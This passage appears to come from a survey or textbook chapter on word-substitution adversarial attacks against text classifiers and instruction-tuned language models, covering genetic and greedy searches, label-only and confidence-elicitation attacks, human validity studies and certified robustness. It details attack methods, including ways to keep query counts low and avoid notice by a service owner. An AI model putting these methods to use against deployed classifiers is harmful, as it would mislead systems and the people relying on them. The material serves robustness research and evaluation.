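Limiting the distance between word vectors preserves meaning only if nearby words have similar meanings. Standard embeddings such as GloVe don't guarantee this because they are learned from the contexts in which words appear, and "expensive" and "inexpensive" appear in nearly identical contexts. *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints* (Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues, 2016) lists the five nearest GloVe neighbours of "expensive" as "pricey", "cheaper", "costly", "overpriced" and "inexpensive". An attack that chose replacements from this list could reverse the meaning of a complaint about prices.

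Their method, counter-fitting, adjusts existing vectors to fit lists of known synonyms and antonyms. It measures the distance between two words as d = 1 − cos(u, w), where u and w are their vectors, and minimizes the sum of three penalties:

- For each pair of antonyms, the penalty is max(0, 1 − d), which pushes the two vectors apart until they are at right angles.
- For each pair of synonyms, the penalty is d, which pulls the vectors together.
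- For each pair of words that were close together originally, the penalty is max(0, d_new − d_old), which discourages them from drifting apart.

For example, two vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.7 have d = 0.3. The penalty is 0.7 if the words are antonyms and 0.3 if they are synonyms. The third penalty preserves the information in the original vectors about words that appear in neither list.

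Mrkšić and colleagues used 12,802 antonym pairs and 31,828 synonym pairs for a vocabulary of about 76,000 words. Afterwards, the nearest neighbours of "expensive" were "costly", "pricy", "overpriced", "pricey" and "afford". On a test of word-pair similarity, the correlation between GloVe and human rankings rose from 0.41 to 0.58.

The neighbours after counter-fitting are better, but they can't always replace the original word. The neighbours of "expensive" include "afford", and those of "British" include "London" and "BBC". Names are a particular problem because a list of antonyms would not normally include pairs such as "ABC" and "NBC".

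### One replacement in the genetic attack

Alzantot and colleagues built their attack on counter-fitted GloVe vectors. It is a black-box attack that relies on the model's probability for each label. A subroutine named Perturb replaces one word at a time:

1. It picks a word at random, excluding common articles and prepositions. Words with more close neighbours have a higher chance of being picked.
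2. It finds the word's eight nearest neighbours and discards any at a Euclidean distance of more than 0.5.
3. It scores the remaining candidates with a language model, which estimates how well each one fits the surrounding words, and keeps the best four.
4. It tries each of the four in the text and keeps the one that gives the wrong label the highest probability.

If the vectors have length 1, a distance of 0.5 corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.875, which is slightly stricter than HotFlip's limit. But the limit applies to each replacement separately, because Perturb looks up the neighbours of the word currently in the text. A word replaced twice can therefore end up more than 0.5 from the original.

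### The genetic search

Alzantot and colleagues used a genetic algorithm, which maintains a population of solutions and combines the better ones, instead of applying Perturb repeatedly to one text. They start with 60 copies of the original text and replace one word in each. In every generation, the algorithm scores each version by the probability the model assigns to the wrong label, then checks whether the highest-scoring version fools the model. If not, that version passes unchanged to the next generation, and the algorithm creates 59 new ones. For each new version, it picks two parents at random with probabilities proportional to their scores, takes each word from one parent or the other with equal probability, and then uses Perturb to change one more word.

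One of their examples is a review that complains of "terrible acting, terrible plot, and terrible choice of actors". The model initially gives "negative" a probability of 78% and "positive" 22%. The replacements in the following generation come from the published example, but the intermediate probabilities are invented for illustration.

Suppose one version replaces the first "terrible" with "horrific" and reaches 30% positive, another replaces "kids" with "youngsters" and reaches 26%, and a third replaces "considered" with "regarded" and reaches 24%. None of them fools the model, so the attack keeps the version with "horrific", which scored highest, unchanged. If these three were the whole population, their chances of being picked as a parent would be 37.5%, 32.5% and 30%.

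Suppose the algorithm picks the versions with "horrific" and "youngsters". They differ at two positions, so a new version has a one-in-four chance of inheriting both replacements. If it does, Perturb might then replace the second "terrible" with "horrific", which raises the probability of "positive" to 41%, more than the other three candidates would. The new version has three replacements and a much better chance of becoming a parent in the next generation.

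The published result replaces all three uses of "terrible" with "horrific" or "horrifying", "considered" with "regarded", and "kids" with "youngsters". The model labels this version positive with a probability of 59.8%, though only five of its roughly 40 words changed.

### How often the genetic attack succeeded

An attack's success rate is the share of correctly classified inputs that it can alter to change the model's answer. Alzantot and colleagues measured it on 1,000 reviews from IMDB, a standard collection of film reviews, and 500 sentence pairs from SNLI, where the model must decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. They allowed up to 20 generations and counted an attack as a failure if it changed more than 20% of the words in a review or 25% of the words in the second SNLI sentence.

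| Search | Data | Success rate | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturb applied greedily | IMDB | 52% | 19% |
| Genetic algorithm | IMDB | 97% | 14.7% |
| Genetic algorithm | SNLI | 70% | 23% |

The greedy baseline uses the same Perturb subroutine, so the gain in success rate from 52% to 97% comes from the search. The IMDB model had 90% accuracy on unaltered reviews, but a 97% success rate means it correctly classifies every version the attack allows for at most about 3% of reviews. The success rate was lower on SNLI largely because the second sentences average only nine words, so the 25% limit usually allows two replacements. Sometimes one was enough, as when changing "runner" to "racer" in a sentence about heading for the finish line changed the model's answer from implication to contradiction.

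Volunteers mostly gave the altered reviews their original labels, and retraining the model on altered reviews did not make it more robust.

The method uses four queries for every replacement, so a generation takes about 240 queries, and an attack that fails after 20 generations takes nearly 5,000. Much of the later work tried to reduce the number of queries.

### Ranking words and changing the candidates

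An attacker can save queries by first finding the words that most affect the model's prediction. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency* (Ren, Deng and colleagues, 2019) introduced PWWS, which takes its candidates from WordNet, as the synonym-swapping spammer of Dalvi and colleagues did. PWWS scores each position by combining the word's saliency, or how much the prediction depends on it, with how much the best synonym lowers the probability of the correct label. It then replaces words in order of this score, highest first, until the model misclassifies the text.

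WordNet lists synonyms by meaning, so it avoids the problem of antonyms with similar vectors. But a word can have several meanings, and a synonym for one may not fit the sentence. In TextAttack, a public library of text attacks, the only constraints on PWWS are that it can't replace stop words or change the same word twice.

TextFooler, introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019), ranks words by how much removing each one reduces the model's confidence in its answer. It then goes down the ranking, trying neighbours from counter-fitted vectors, until the label changes. Each replacement must have the same part of speech as the original word and a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 with it, and the whole text must stay similar to the original, as measured by a separate sentence encoder. The word-level similarity limit is much looser than the genetic attack's, so TextFooler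 depends more on the sentence encoder to reject bad replacements.

Jin and colleagues report that the attack's computation grows only linearly with the length of the text. They also showed that the attack worked on BERT, a language model pretrained on large amounts of text and then adapted to a particular task, as well as on the older kinds of network that Alzantot and colleagues had attacked.

Synonym lists and word vectors give the same candidates for a word whatever sentence it appears in. Li, Ma and colleagues addressed this in 2020 with BERT-Attack, which uses BERT, a model trained to predict missing words, to generate replacements that fit the context. The attack ranks the words in the text by their influence on the target model, then tries up to 48 replacements for each, starting with the most influential word.

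The weakness of this approach is that a word can fit a sentence perfectly and still change its meaning. BERT might well suggest both "good" and "bad" for the gap in "this was a ___ movie". *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (Singh, Brownlee and Elawady, 2026) shows film reviews in which a related attack, BAE, chose replacements that fit grammatically but meant something different from the original words. It replaced "powerful" with "short" in one review, and "sorrow" with "humor" and "tears" with "greed" in another.

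Singh and colleagues proposed a genetic attack that searches for GloVe vectors that suit the four words on either side of the chosen position. It sets no minimum for similarity in meaning. On short film reviews, it reduced BERT's accuracy from 84.2% to 19.5%, while BAE reduced it to 36.5%, but it changed about 21% of the words, compared with 14% for BAE. In their examples, attacks also replace names with other names, such as "Melbourne" with other Australian cities. They suggest detecting names automatically so that an attack can leave them unchanged.

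An attack's source of candidate words and its search method are largely independent choices. SememePSO, the attack from *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization* (2019), finds candidates by comparing words' sememes, which are basic units of meaning. It searches with a particle swarm, in which many altered texts move towards the best ones found so far. The paper also runs genetic and greedy searches with several sources of candidates. When two attacks differ in both candidate source and search method, one can't tell from their success rates which difference mattered.

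### Attacks that see only the label

All of these attacks except the gradient-based ones rely on the model's probabilities to judge whether a replacement helped. In *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting*, Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi (2020) assumed that the attacker sees only the predicted label. The attacker then usually learns nothing from a single replacement, because the label stays the same.

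The attack first finds a text that fools the model, then makes it more similar to the original. To find this text, it replaces words at random positions with random synonyms until the label changes or it has altered 30% of the text. It then restores original words one at a time, starting with those that bring the text closest to the original, for as long as the model still errs. Finally, a genetic algorithm searches for better synonyms, scoring each version by its similarity to the original and keeping only those that fool the model.

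On IMDB reviews classified by BERT, the random start changed about 20% of the words. Restoring words reduced this to 6%, and the genetic algorithm reduced it to 3.1%. The overall success rate was 98.9%. The later steps need a review that BERT already misclassifies, so random synonyms must fool BERT on nearly every review, either on the first try or after restarts. On images, by contrast, random noise of the permitted size rarely fools a network.

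Maheshwary and colleagues reported that their attack fooled a model on IMDB 99.8% of the time with 2.9% of words changed, compared with 97% and 14.7% for the attack by Alzantot and colleagues on the same type of model. Their attacker had less information but more replacements to choose from. It could use the 50 nearest neighbours with the same part of speech, whereas Alzantot and colleagues allowed at most eight within a fixed distance. Their attack also restored original words to reduce the number of changes, a step the earlier attack lacked.

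The longer lists include some poor synonyms. In one example, the attack changed "ski resorts" to "skating resorts" in a sentence about how far away the resorts are. The model then stopped predicting that another sentence about ski resorts implied this one, and its new prediction is arguably correct.

The table summarizes how the main attacks differ. All except the last use the model's probabilities.

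| Attack | Source of candidates | Constraints | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alzantot and colleagues | 8 nearest counter-fitted neighbours | Distance up to 0.5; language model keeps 4; up to 20% or 25% of words changed | Genetic algorithm, 60 versions, up to 20 generations |
| PWWS | WordNet synonyms | No stop words; each word changed once | Greedy, ranked by saliency and effect of best synonym |
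| TextFooler | Counter-fitted neighbours | Word similarity at least 0.5; same part of speech; sentence similarity | Greedy, ranked by effect of removing each word |
| BERT-Attack | Up to 48 suggestions from BERT | Up to 40% of words changed | Greedy, ranked by influence on the prediction |
| Maheshwary and colleagues | 50 nearest counter-fitted neighbours | Same part of speech; up to 30% of words changed at the start | Random start, restoring words, then genetic algorithm |

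### Reducing the number of queries

An attacker may have to pay for each query to a commercial service, and the owner may notice an account that sends hundreds of nearly identical texts. *Minimizing Queries, Maximizing Impact* (Enhos, Wein and Alfeld, 2025) therefore prepares a dictionary of effective replacements in advance. It takes 200 common words from IMDB reviews, runs a modified TextFooler on reviews that contain them, and records which replacements helped change the label.

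Each replacement's score rises with the drop in the model's confidence, the replacement's estimated importance and how often it has changed labels. The score falls if the replacement makes the text less similar to the original. Positive and negative reviews have separate dictionaries because a swap that works in one direction often fails in the other. For example, changing "brilliant" to "brainy" can make a positive review look negative, but the reverse swap doesn't necessarily make a negative review look positive. Enhos and colleagues attribute this to differences in the words' frequency and contexts.

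To attack a new review, the program checks its label, then applies the highest-scoring replacements until the label changes. It then restores any words it didn't need to replace. Enhos and colleagues compared this attack with earlier ones on 1,000 IMDB reviews, using a BERT classifier they had trained on 1,000 reviews. E2A, the closest competitor, learns in advance which words are important but doesn't rank their replacements.

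| Attack | Success rate | Words changed | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| PWWS | 97.39% | 7.35% | 1,439 |
| TextFooler | 99.01% | 14.06% | 107 |
| BERT-Attack | 99.58% | 4.23% | 787 |
| SememePSO | 100.00% | 8.13% | 104,624 |
| E2A | 99.36% | 4.07% | 39.26 |
| Dictionary, after 2,000 earlier attacks | 99.70% | 5.35% | 27.49 |
| Dictionary from a similar model, no earlier attacks | 97.73% | 5.03% | 31.22 |

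The attacks all have similarly high success rates, but their query counts differ by a factor of almost 4,000. SememePSO uses more than 100,000 queries, yet its success rate is less than a percentage point higher than TextFooler's.

The average of 27.49 queries excludes the work of building the dictionary, which took at least 100,000 attacks. For that result, Enhos and colleagues built the dictionary by attacking the target model itself and refined its scores with 2,000 attacks on test reviews. An attacker who worries about detection could hardly do this. The last row is more relevant to such an attacker because its dictionary came from a different model. The attack still succeeded 97.73% of the time, with about 31 queries.

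The figure for TextFooler looks too low. IMDB reviews average 215 words in Maheshwary and colleagues' data, and *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms* (2025) notes that greedy ranking like TextFooler's takes one query per word before the first replacement. In that paper's IMDB tests, greedy attacks averaged between 303 and 593 queries. Enhos and colleagues may have used shorter texts or counted queries differently, so their figures are more useful for comparing attacks within the table than for estimating how many queries an attack needs elsewhere.

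Label-only attacks have also come to use fewer queries. *LBA* (2026) fixes the number of queries in advance and searches within that limit for adversarial text that is as fluent and as similar to the original as possible. This suits attacks on services that limit how many requests a user can send.

### Substitutions against large language models

Most of these results concern BERT or older networks trained for a single task. A large language model can do the same classification from instructions, but users of commercial models often see only the generated answer, not its probability.

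Formento, Foo and Ng (2025), in *Confidence Elicitation*, got around this by prompting the model for several guesses at the label, then prompting it to rate its confidence in each guess on a five-level scale from "Lowest" to "Highest". Their program converts the ratings into points from 1 to 5, adds up the points for each label and turns the totals into estimated probabilities. If the correct label gets 40 points and the only other label gets 10, the correct label's estimated probability is roughly 80%.

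The attack chooses up to five words at random and tries counter-fitted synonyms for each. It keeps a replacement if the estimated probability of the correct label falls, and it rejects texts that a sentence encoder rates below 0.84 in similarity to the original. In one example, a review called a film "a refreshingly serious look at young women", and Llama-3-8B-Instruct correctly classified it as positive. The estimated probability of "negative" rose from 13% to 33% when "blithely" replaced "refreshingly", and to 78% when "heed" also replaced "look". The new text is barely grammatical and no longer contains "refreshingly", the word that expressed most of the praise.

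Formento and colleagues tested two models on film-review sentences (SST-2), news topics (AG News) and yes-or-no questions that require several facts (StrategyQA). They compared their attack with SSPAttack, an earlier label-only method. The query counts are averages over successful attacks.

| Model | Data | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Success rate | Queries | SSPAttack success | SSPAttack queries |
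|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | SST-2 | 90.6% | 72.7% | 19.7% | 25.6 | 9.7% | 83.0 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | AG News | 61.6% | 43.1% | 30.7% | 42.4 | 26.7% | 152.9 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | StrategyQA | 60.2% | 32.7% | 45.7% | 11.0 | 29.7% | 19.8 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | SST-2 | 87.9% | 71.8% | 17.9% | 24.5 | 14.1% | 73.5 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | AG News | 66.0% | 40.8% | 38.3% | 42.7 | 20.0% | 158.7 |
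| Mistral-7B-Instruct | StrategyQA | 59.9% | 36.2% | 39.3% | 11.4 | 31.0% | 21.3 |

Attackers that asked for confidence succeeded more often and used about a quarter to half as many queries. Asking the language model to produce the word substitutions itself succeeded less than 4% of the time.

The attack succeeded most often on StrategyQA, where both models were right only about 60% of the time before the attack. With only two possible answers, many of their correct answers were probably uncertain and therefore easy to change. The results on SST-2 are better evidence because the models could do that task well. The attack succeeded on fewer than one in five SST-2 sentences.

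On similar one-sentence film reviews, Maheshwary and colleagues found that TextFooler reduced BERT's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5%. The language models that Formento and colleagues attacked therefore look more robust than BERT, but some of the difference comes from the attack. TextFooler used BERT's actual probabilities and attacked the most important words first, while Formento and colleagues used the model's stated confidence and chose up to five words at random. Their success rate rose when the attack could change more words or try more synonyms, so it could be well above 20%.

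*PivotAttack* (2026) suggests that better searches can still improve on such results. It looks for groups of words that together keep the prediction from changing, since ranking words individually can miss these groups. The paper reports that the attack succeeds more often and uses fewer queries than earlier label-only attacks, on both traditional classifiers and large language models.

Formento and colleagues tested models with only 7 to 8 billion parameters, which are old by 2026 standards. Their results show that synonym attacks can still work on instruction-following models, but are weak evidence about how often such attacks would fool the strongest current models.

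## Whether perturbed images and texts keep their original label

A word-substitution attack counts as successful when the model changes its answer, but the new answer is an error only if readers would still give the text its original label. Alzantot and colleagues tested this for their genetic attack by asking 20 volunteers to label 100 altered film reviews as positive or negative, and 92.3% of the responses matched the original sentiment. The volunteers also rated the similarity of the altered reviews to the originals from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very different), giving an average of 2.23.

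Alzantot and colleagues call that difference small, although 2.23 is close to the middle of the scale. The volunteers did not label any unaltered reviews, so some of the 7.7% of mismatches may come from reviews that were already unclear. Film reviews are also a favourable test for the attack, because it could change at most 20% of the words and readers had the rest to judge from.

### Keeping the label and keeping the meaning

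In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) asked crowdworkers whether an attack's changes preserved the original meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They objected to asking about similarity because people tend to call two texts similar when they share most of their words. Ten people rated each of 100 successful examples for every combination of attack and dataset. The genetic attack averaged 2.70 and TextFooler 3.28, both below 4 ("agree"). In one case, TextFooler turned "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The classifier's prediction changed from positive to negative, and a reader might well judge the new text negative too.

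A text can keep its label even when its meaning changes. Replacing "thriller" with "comedy" in a glowing review changes the description of the film but not the sentiment. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) measured changes in both meaning and label. They showed 378 participants film and service reviews of up to 50 words, altered by nine attacks. Participants gave 71.86% of the altered texts the original label, compared with 88.78% of unaltered texts. Dyrmishi and colleagues emphasize that people put 28.14% of the altered texts in a different class, but the alterations account for only about 17 points of that, because people also disagreed with the original label on 11.22% of the unaltered texts.

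The word substitutions changed the meaning of the texts more than their labels. The average rating for how well meaning was preserved was 2.11, on a scale from 1 (not preserved) to 4 (preserved). Changing more words lowered this rating but had no measurable effect on how often people gave the original label. Limiting the number of changed words, the closest equivalent in text to an l_p radius, therefore does little to preserve the label.

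The figures least favorable to the attacks come from Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Validity of Word-level Adversarial Attacks with Large Language Models*. Five of the paper's authors scored from 1 to 5 how well altered texts kept their meaning, and a successful attack no longer counted if they judged its text invalid. The table compares the four attacks that appear in both Dyrmishi and colleagues' study (middle two columns) and Zhou and colleagues' study (last two columns).

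| Attack | Readers gave original label | Meaning preserved (1 to 4) | Success before judging | Success with valid texts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | 55.4% | 1.70 | 99.6% | 11.7% |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 2.09 | 87.6% | 29.0% |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 2.47 | 98.8% | 17.8% |
| Faster version of Alzantot and colleagues' attack | 84.2% | 2.67 | 94.3% | 28.8% |

BAE does badly in both studies. Readers gave its texts the original label little more often than the half expected from guessing between two labels. TextFooler's results are harder to interpret because readers gave its texts the original label almost as often as they did for unaltered texts, yet the last two columns imply that only 18% of its successful texts were valid.

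Much of this discrepancy probably arises because Dyrmishi and colleagues asked for the label, while Zhou and colleagues scored the meaning. Zhou and colleagues don't report which dataset they used for this comparison, how many texts they judged, or what score a text needed to count as valid. That cut-off can make a large difference. In a later test on film-review sentences, they trained a small language model to give the same kind of score. TextFooler's success rate against BERT fell from 93.9% to 50.3% when texts had to score at least 2, and to 16.0% when they had to score at least 3.

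The 17.8% figure is therefore good evidence that TextFooler often changes a text's meaning. It is a poor estimate of how often the attack truly fools the model, because a perturbation set for classification only has to preserve the label. The readers' labels are a more relevant measure of that.

People also find it hard to write substitutions that keep the original label. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), human attackers changed a sentiment classifier's answer about half the time, with an average of only 10.9 queries. But other readers judged that just 58% of these successful texts had kept their sentiment. Better word lists alone may not solve the problem, since weakening the sentiment is one of the easiest ways to change a classifier's answer.

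### Why many substitutes are not synonyms

Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, examined 26,600 cases in which PWWS replaced a word in a news story with one from WordNet. PWWS draws on synonyms for all of a word's senses without checking which sense the sentence uses. In "I highly recommend it", for example, "recommend" expresses a good opinion, and WordNet's synonym for that sense is "commend". But PWWS can also replace it with "urge" or "advocate", which are synonyms for "recommend" in the sense of pushing for something.

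Only about 20% of the replacements were synonyms in the right sense. Another 75% were synonyms in a different sense, and about 4% were other forms of the same word, such as a different tense.

Chiang and Lee found even fewer synonyms among the candidates that other attacks use. They took 30 candidates for each word TextFooler had replaced and sorted them with WordNet.

| Source of 30 candidates | Synonyms, right sense | Synonyms, other sense | Antonyms | Forms of the same word | Other words |
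|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-fitted neighbours | 0.22 | 1.01 | 0 | 1.55 | 27.22 |
| BERT, with the word hidden | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.57 | 28.93 |
| BERT, with the word visible | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.09 | 1.19 | 27.99 |

When the original word was hidden, BERT's replacements were antonyms almost as often as they were synonyms with the right sense. Counter-fitting removed antonyms from a word's nearest neighbours, as its designers intended, but most of the remaining neighbours were not synonyms.

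These counts don't measure the share of texts that lost their label, because a word missing from WordNet's synonym lists may still fit the sentence. The labels in this dataset are news topics, and replacing "recommend" with "urge" won't turn a sports story into a business story. Chiang and Lee require an attack to preserve meaning, so they call such swaps invalid. Using a synonym for the wrong sense of a word is more likely to change the label of a review, where the opinion can depend on a single word.

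Crowdworkers reached a similar verdict in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021). For each attack, they rated 100 word pairs in isolation and another 100 within a short stretch of the text, and they generally disagreed that the new word preserved the meaning. PWWS and TextFooler received similar ratings for isolated pairs, but PWWS's ratings were lower for pairs shown in context, as one would expect if many of its substitutes are synonyms for the wrong sense of the original word.

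### Automatic validity checks

An attack may consider thousands of texts, too many for people to judge, so it relies on automatic checks. These usually include a minimum similarity between the vectors of the original word and its replacement, a minimum similarity between the vectors of the original and changed texts, and a grammar checker. Morris and colleagues used human ratings to find suitable limits. Raters began to agree that the meaning was the same at a word similarity of about 0.9 and a sentence similarity of about 0.98. TextFooler had required a word similarity of only 0.5.

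With the stricter limits and a grammar checker, TextFooler's success rate on film-review sentences fell from 86.6% to 10.6%, while the average rating for preserved meaning rose from 3.37 to 4.18. The success rate fell by at least 71 percentage points on all five datasets. The word limit had the largest effect: removing it raised the success rate on film-review sentences to 52.9%, while removing the grammar checker raised it only to 11.6%.

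Morris and colleagues conclude that models are relatively robust to substitutions that preserve meaning and grammar. But strict limits on substitutions also reject some valid ones, so the 10.6% may understate how often a valid attack exists.

Zhou and colleagues offer some evidence for this. They ran four attacks on film-review sentences and had GPT-4 judge the results. On average, the attacks succeeded on 86.2% of inputs, but only 25.6% of inputs yielded a successful attack whose text GPT-4 considered valid. They then added their small scoring model to the search, so that an attack rejected any candidate scoring below 3 and kept looking. The overall success rate fell to 52.3%, but success with valid texts rose to 37.8%. In one review, TextFooler had replaced "greatest" with "worst". With the added check, it used "noblest" instead, and the classifier still erred.

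This check raises the average time per successful example from 2.9 to 34.1 seconds. The small model was trained on GPT-4's scores, so GPT-4's evaluation of it is not independent. GPT-4's scores matched the human scores exactly 72% of the time and came within one point 99% of the time, but on a five-point scale a one-point difference can change whether a text counts as valid.

Chiang and Lee tested each of the older checks separately. For word similarity, they measured how well it separates synonyms in the right sense from other replacements, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The score was 0.98 against antonyms, 0.627 against synonyms in the wrong sense, and 0.433 against other forms of the same word. The last score is so low because those forms are often more similar to the original word than its synonyms are. A stricter limit on similarity therefore favours changes of tense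 or number over synonyms.

The grammar checker misses most of those changes. Chiang and Lee put an average of 4.37 wrong verb forms into each of 1,039 correct sentences, and LanguageTool, the checker that Morris and colleagues used, reported an average of 0.97 errors per sentence. Sentence similarity also did poorly at catching reversed meanings, since swapping in antonyms lowered it about as much as swapping in synonyms.

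These weaknesses help explain one of the surviving examples from Morris and colleagues, in which changing "Skip the film" to "Skip the films" switched BERT's prediction from negative to positive. The new sentence is slightly odd, but nobody would take it for praise, so the new prediction is wrong.

Some benchmark designers use people as the final check. *Adversarial GLUE* (2021), which applies attacks to a standard collection of language tests, first discarded 60% to 80% of the altered texts because they changed too many words or didn't fool other models. Human annotators then judged the rest, and the benchmark dropped 30% to 40% of those because the annotators disagreed with one another and another 20% to 30% because the label had changed. Overall, the filtering removed about 90% of the altered texts.

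### How invalid texts distort success rates and training

Suppose a model classifies 100 reviews correctly and an attack changes its answer on 90 of them. The attack's success rate is 90%, and robust accuracy on these reviews appears to be at most 10%. If readers find that 30 of the 90 altered texts have changed sentiment, the model answered those correctly. Only 60 errors remain, so robust accuracy is at most 40%. It may be lower, because the attack stopped at its first apparent success on each of those 30 reviews and might have found a text that kept its sentiment and still fooled the model if it had continued.

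Lax checks can also make one attack look better than another. TextFooler's reported success rate was higher than the genetic attack's, but when Morris and colleagues ran both searches under TextFooler's rules, the genetic search succeeded 95.0% of the time and TextFooler's search 91.1%. The genetic search did, however, use about 42 times as many queries.

Invalid texts do more damage in robust training, which selects the member of the set with the highest loss. Suppose a positive review has ten permitted versions, and one of them replaces "greatest" with "worst", which makes it negative. A model that gives the correct label of each version a probability of 0.9 has a loss of −log 0.9, or 0.11, on each of the nine valid versions. The tenth still has the training label "positive", to which the model gives a probability of 0.1, so the loss is −log 0.1, or 2.30.

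Training on randomly chosen versions would use the invalid one a tenth of the time, but adversarial training would use it every time. The better the model has learned what "worst" means, the higher its loss on that version, and training pushes it to treat the two words alike. If the same text also appears in the perturbation set of a negative review, no model can be robust on both reviews. Chains of similar words can create such overlaps even when each word looks like a reasonable substitute for the one before it.

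Morris and colleagues compared how strict and lax examples affect training, generating the examples once instead of searching again at every step. They started with 9,595 film-review sentences and added either 7,382 examples from TextFooler or 825 from its stricter version. Over five runs, TextFooler's examples slightly lowered average accuracy on unaltered sentences, while the stricter ones slightly raised it. Neither set made the model significantly more robust. The sets also differed greatly in size, so invalid labels may not be the only reason for the difference in accuracy.

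### Equal distances and unequal visibility

Image perturbations are limited by a fixed radius instead of a word list, but this doesn't guarantee that the label stays the same either. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) argued in *On the Suitability of L_p-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* that a small l_p distance is neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look alike. For example, a photograph shifted by a pixel or two looks the same but can be far from the original in l_p distance.

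A small l_p norm doesn't guarantee that a perturbed image keeps its label, because the norm depends only on the sizes of the individual changes. Moving the changes to other pixels or reversing their signs leaves every l_p norm the same. For example, an attacker might brighten 20 pixels of a handwritten digit by 0.3. The brightened pixels look like dust if they are scattered, but like a faint pen stroke if they form a line, and that stroke could turn one digit into another.

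The norm of a perturbation also does not depend on the original image. Suppose a photograph shows an animal of brightness 130 against a background of brightness 120, on a scale from 0 to 255. Darkening the animal by 5 and brightening the background by 5 makes the outline disappear. The l_∞ size of this change is 5/255, which is within the standard radius of 8/255 for CIFAR-10. The same change to a black cat on a white sofa would be almost invisible. A radius can therefore be small enough to preserve the labels of most images in a dataset but too large for a few.

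### Invariance attacks

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, used an invariance attack, which changes an image's correct label while the model's answer stays the same. Unlike an ordinary attack, it exploits the model's overstability. They altered MNIST digits towards similar-looking ones from another class, kept the changes within the permitted distance, and asked people to label the results.

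The l_∞ radii usually used on MNIST may be large enough to change which digit people see. At a radius of 0.3, an attacker can draw a new stroke of brightness 0.3 on a black background and dim the existing strokes from 1 to 0.7. At 0.4, the new strokes can reach 0.4 and the old ones can fall to 0.6, so the new strokes are two-thirds as bright. At 0.5, the attacker can make them equally bright. Somewhere below a radius of 0.5, people will start to read a 3 with two added strokes as an 8.

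A network trained to resist changes of this size may ignore the new strokes. The first layer of the MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues trained sets faint pixels to zero, which protects against scattered noise but could also erase a stroke that people can see. Tramèr and colleagues found that defences against ordinary attacks made models more vulnerable to invariance attacks. They attribute this to overly robust features, which predict the label in the training data but stay the same when a change to the image alters its label.

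Their attack also worked on models with a proof of robustness. If people see a different digit in an image that the proof covers, the model is certain to get it wrong. Certified accuracy still counts the original image as a success.

### A ceiling on robust accuracy

The radius of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 is far smaller than the MNIST radii, so invalid images should be rarer there. The best evidence comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* by Bartoldson and colleagues. They produced a model with 73.71% robust accuracy and fitted formulas that predict robust accuracy from network size, the amount of training data and the quality of the generated images. According to these formulas, robust accuracy will rise slowly with scale and level off at about 90%.

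To find out why, they showed people images that AutoAttack had altered to fool their best model. They estimated from the answers that people would also reach only about 90% accuracy, because some of the altered images no longer matched their original labels. Few of these errors can be due to images that were unclear before they were altered, since Bunzel lists an ordinary classifier with 99.50% accuracy on the unaltered test set.

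By a rough calculation, images that no longer fit their original label would account for less than half of the model's failures under attack. The model fails on about 26 of every 100 attacked test images. If people recognize the other 74 correctly and are 90% accurate overall, they reject the original label for about 10 of the 26. The remaining 16 or so are genuine errors by the model.

The agreement between the two estimates of 90% is weaker support than it seems, because one extrapolates about 16 points beyond the researchers' own best model and the other comes from a small study of people. The images in that study were chosen to fool a network. An attack designed to confuse people could find more invalid images within the same radius, so the true ceiling may be lower than 90%. A model that scored above the ceiling would have to give some images labels that people no longer accept.

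## Proving a text classifier correct for every allowed substitution

An attack can miss an error that exists. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, give an example from MNIST. They ran 200 steps of projected gradient descent from ten random starting points on an image of an eight, within an l_∞ radius of 0.1, and the network still classified the worst image they found correctly. An exhaustive search of the same ball found an image that the network classified as a two.

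A film review has too many allowed versions to check one by one. Jia and colleagues therefore trained classifiers so that a short calculation could prove them correct on every version at once.

### A set that depends only on the original text

For a text with words x_1, …, x_L, Jia and colleagues give each position i a substitution set S(x, i), which contains the original word and the words that may replace it. The perturbation set contains every text that takes one word from each of these sets:

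B(x) = { x̃ : x̃_i ∈ S(x, i) for every i }.

This is a product set, so the number of versions is the product of the sizes of the substitution sets. If 45 words in a review have four substitutes each, the review has 5^45 versions, about 3 × 10^31. The median for IMDB reviews is 10^31 versions, and the largest set has 10^271.

Jia and colleagues liken this set to an l_∞ ball, because the attacker can replace every word with a similar one, independently of the others. Neither set limits the number of changes, whereas the genetic attack of Alzantot and colleagues could change at most 20% of a review. The comparison is loose, because each word has a list of neighbours instead of a radius, and some lists are much longer than others.

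The lists themselves come from the counter-fitted neighbours and language model of the genetic attack. But in that attack the permitted replacements depended on the changes already made, so there was no fixed set about which to prove anything. Jia and colleagues made three changes:

- They look up neighbours and compute language-model scores for the original text only, and allow one replacement per position.
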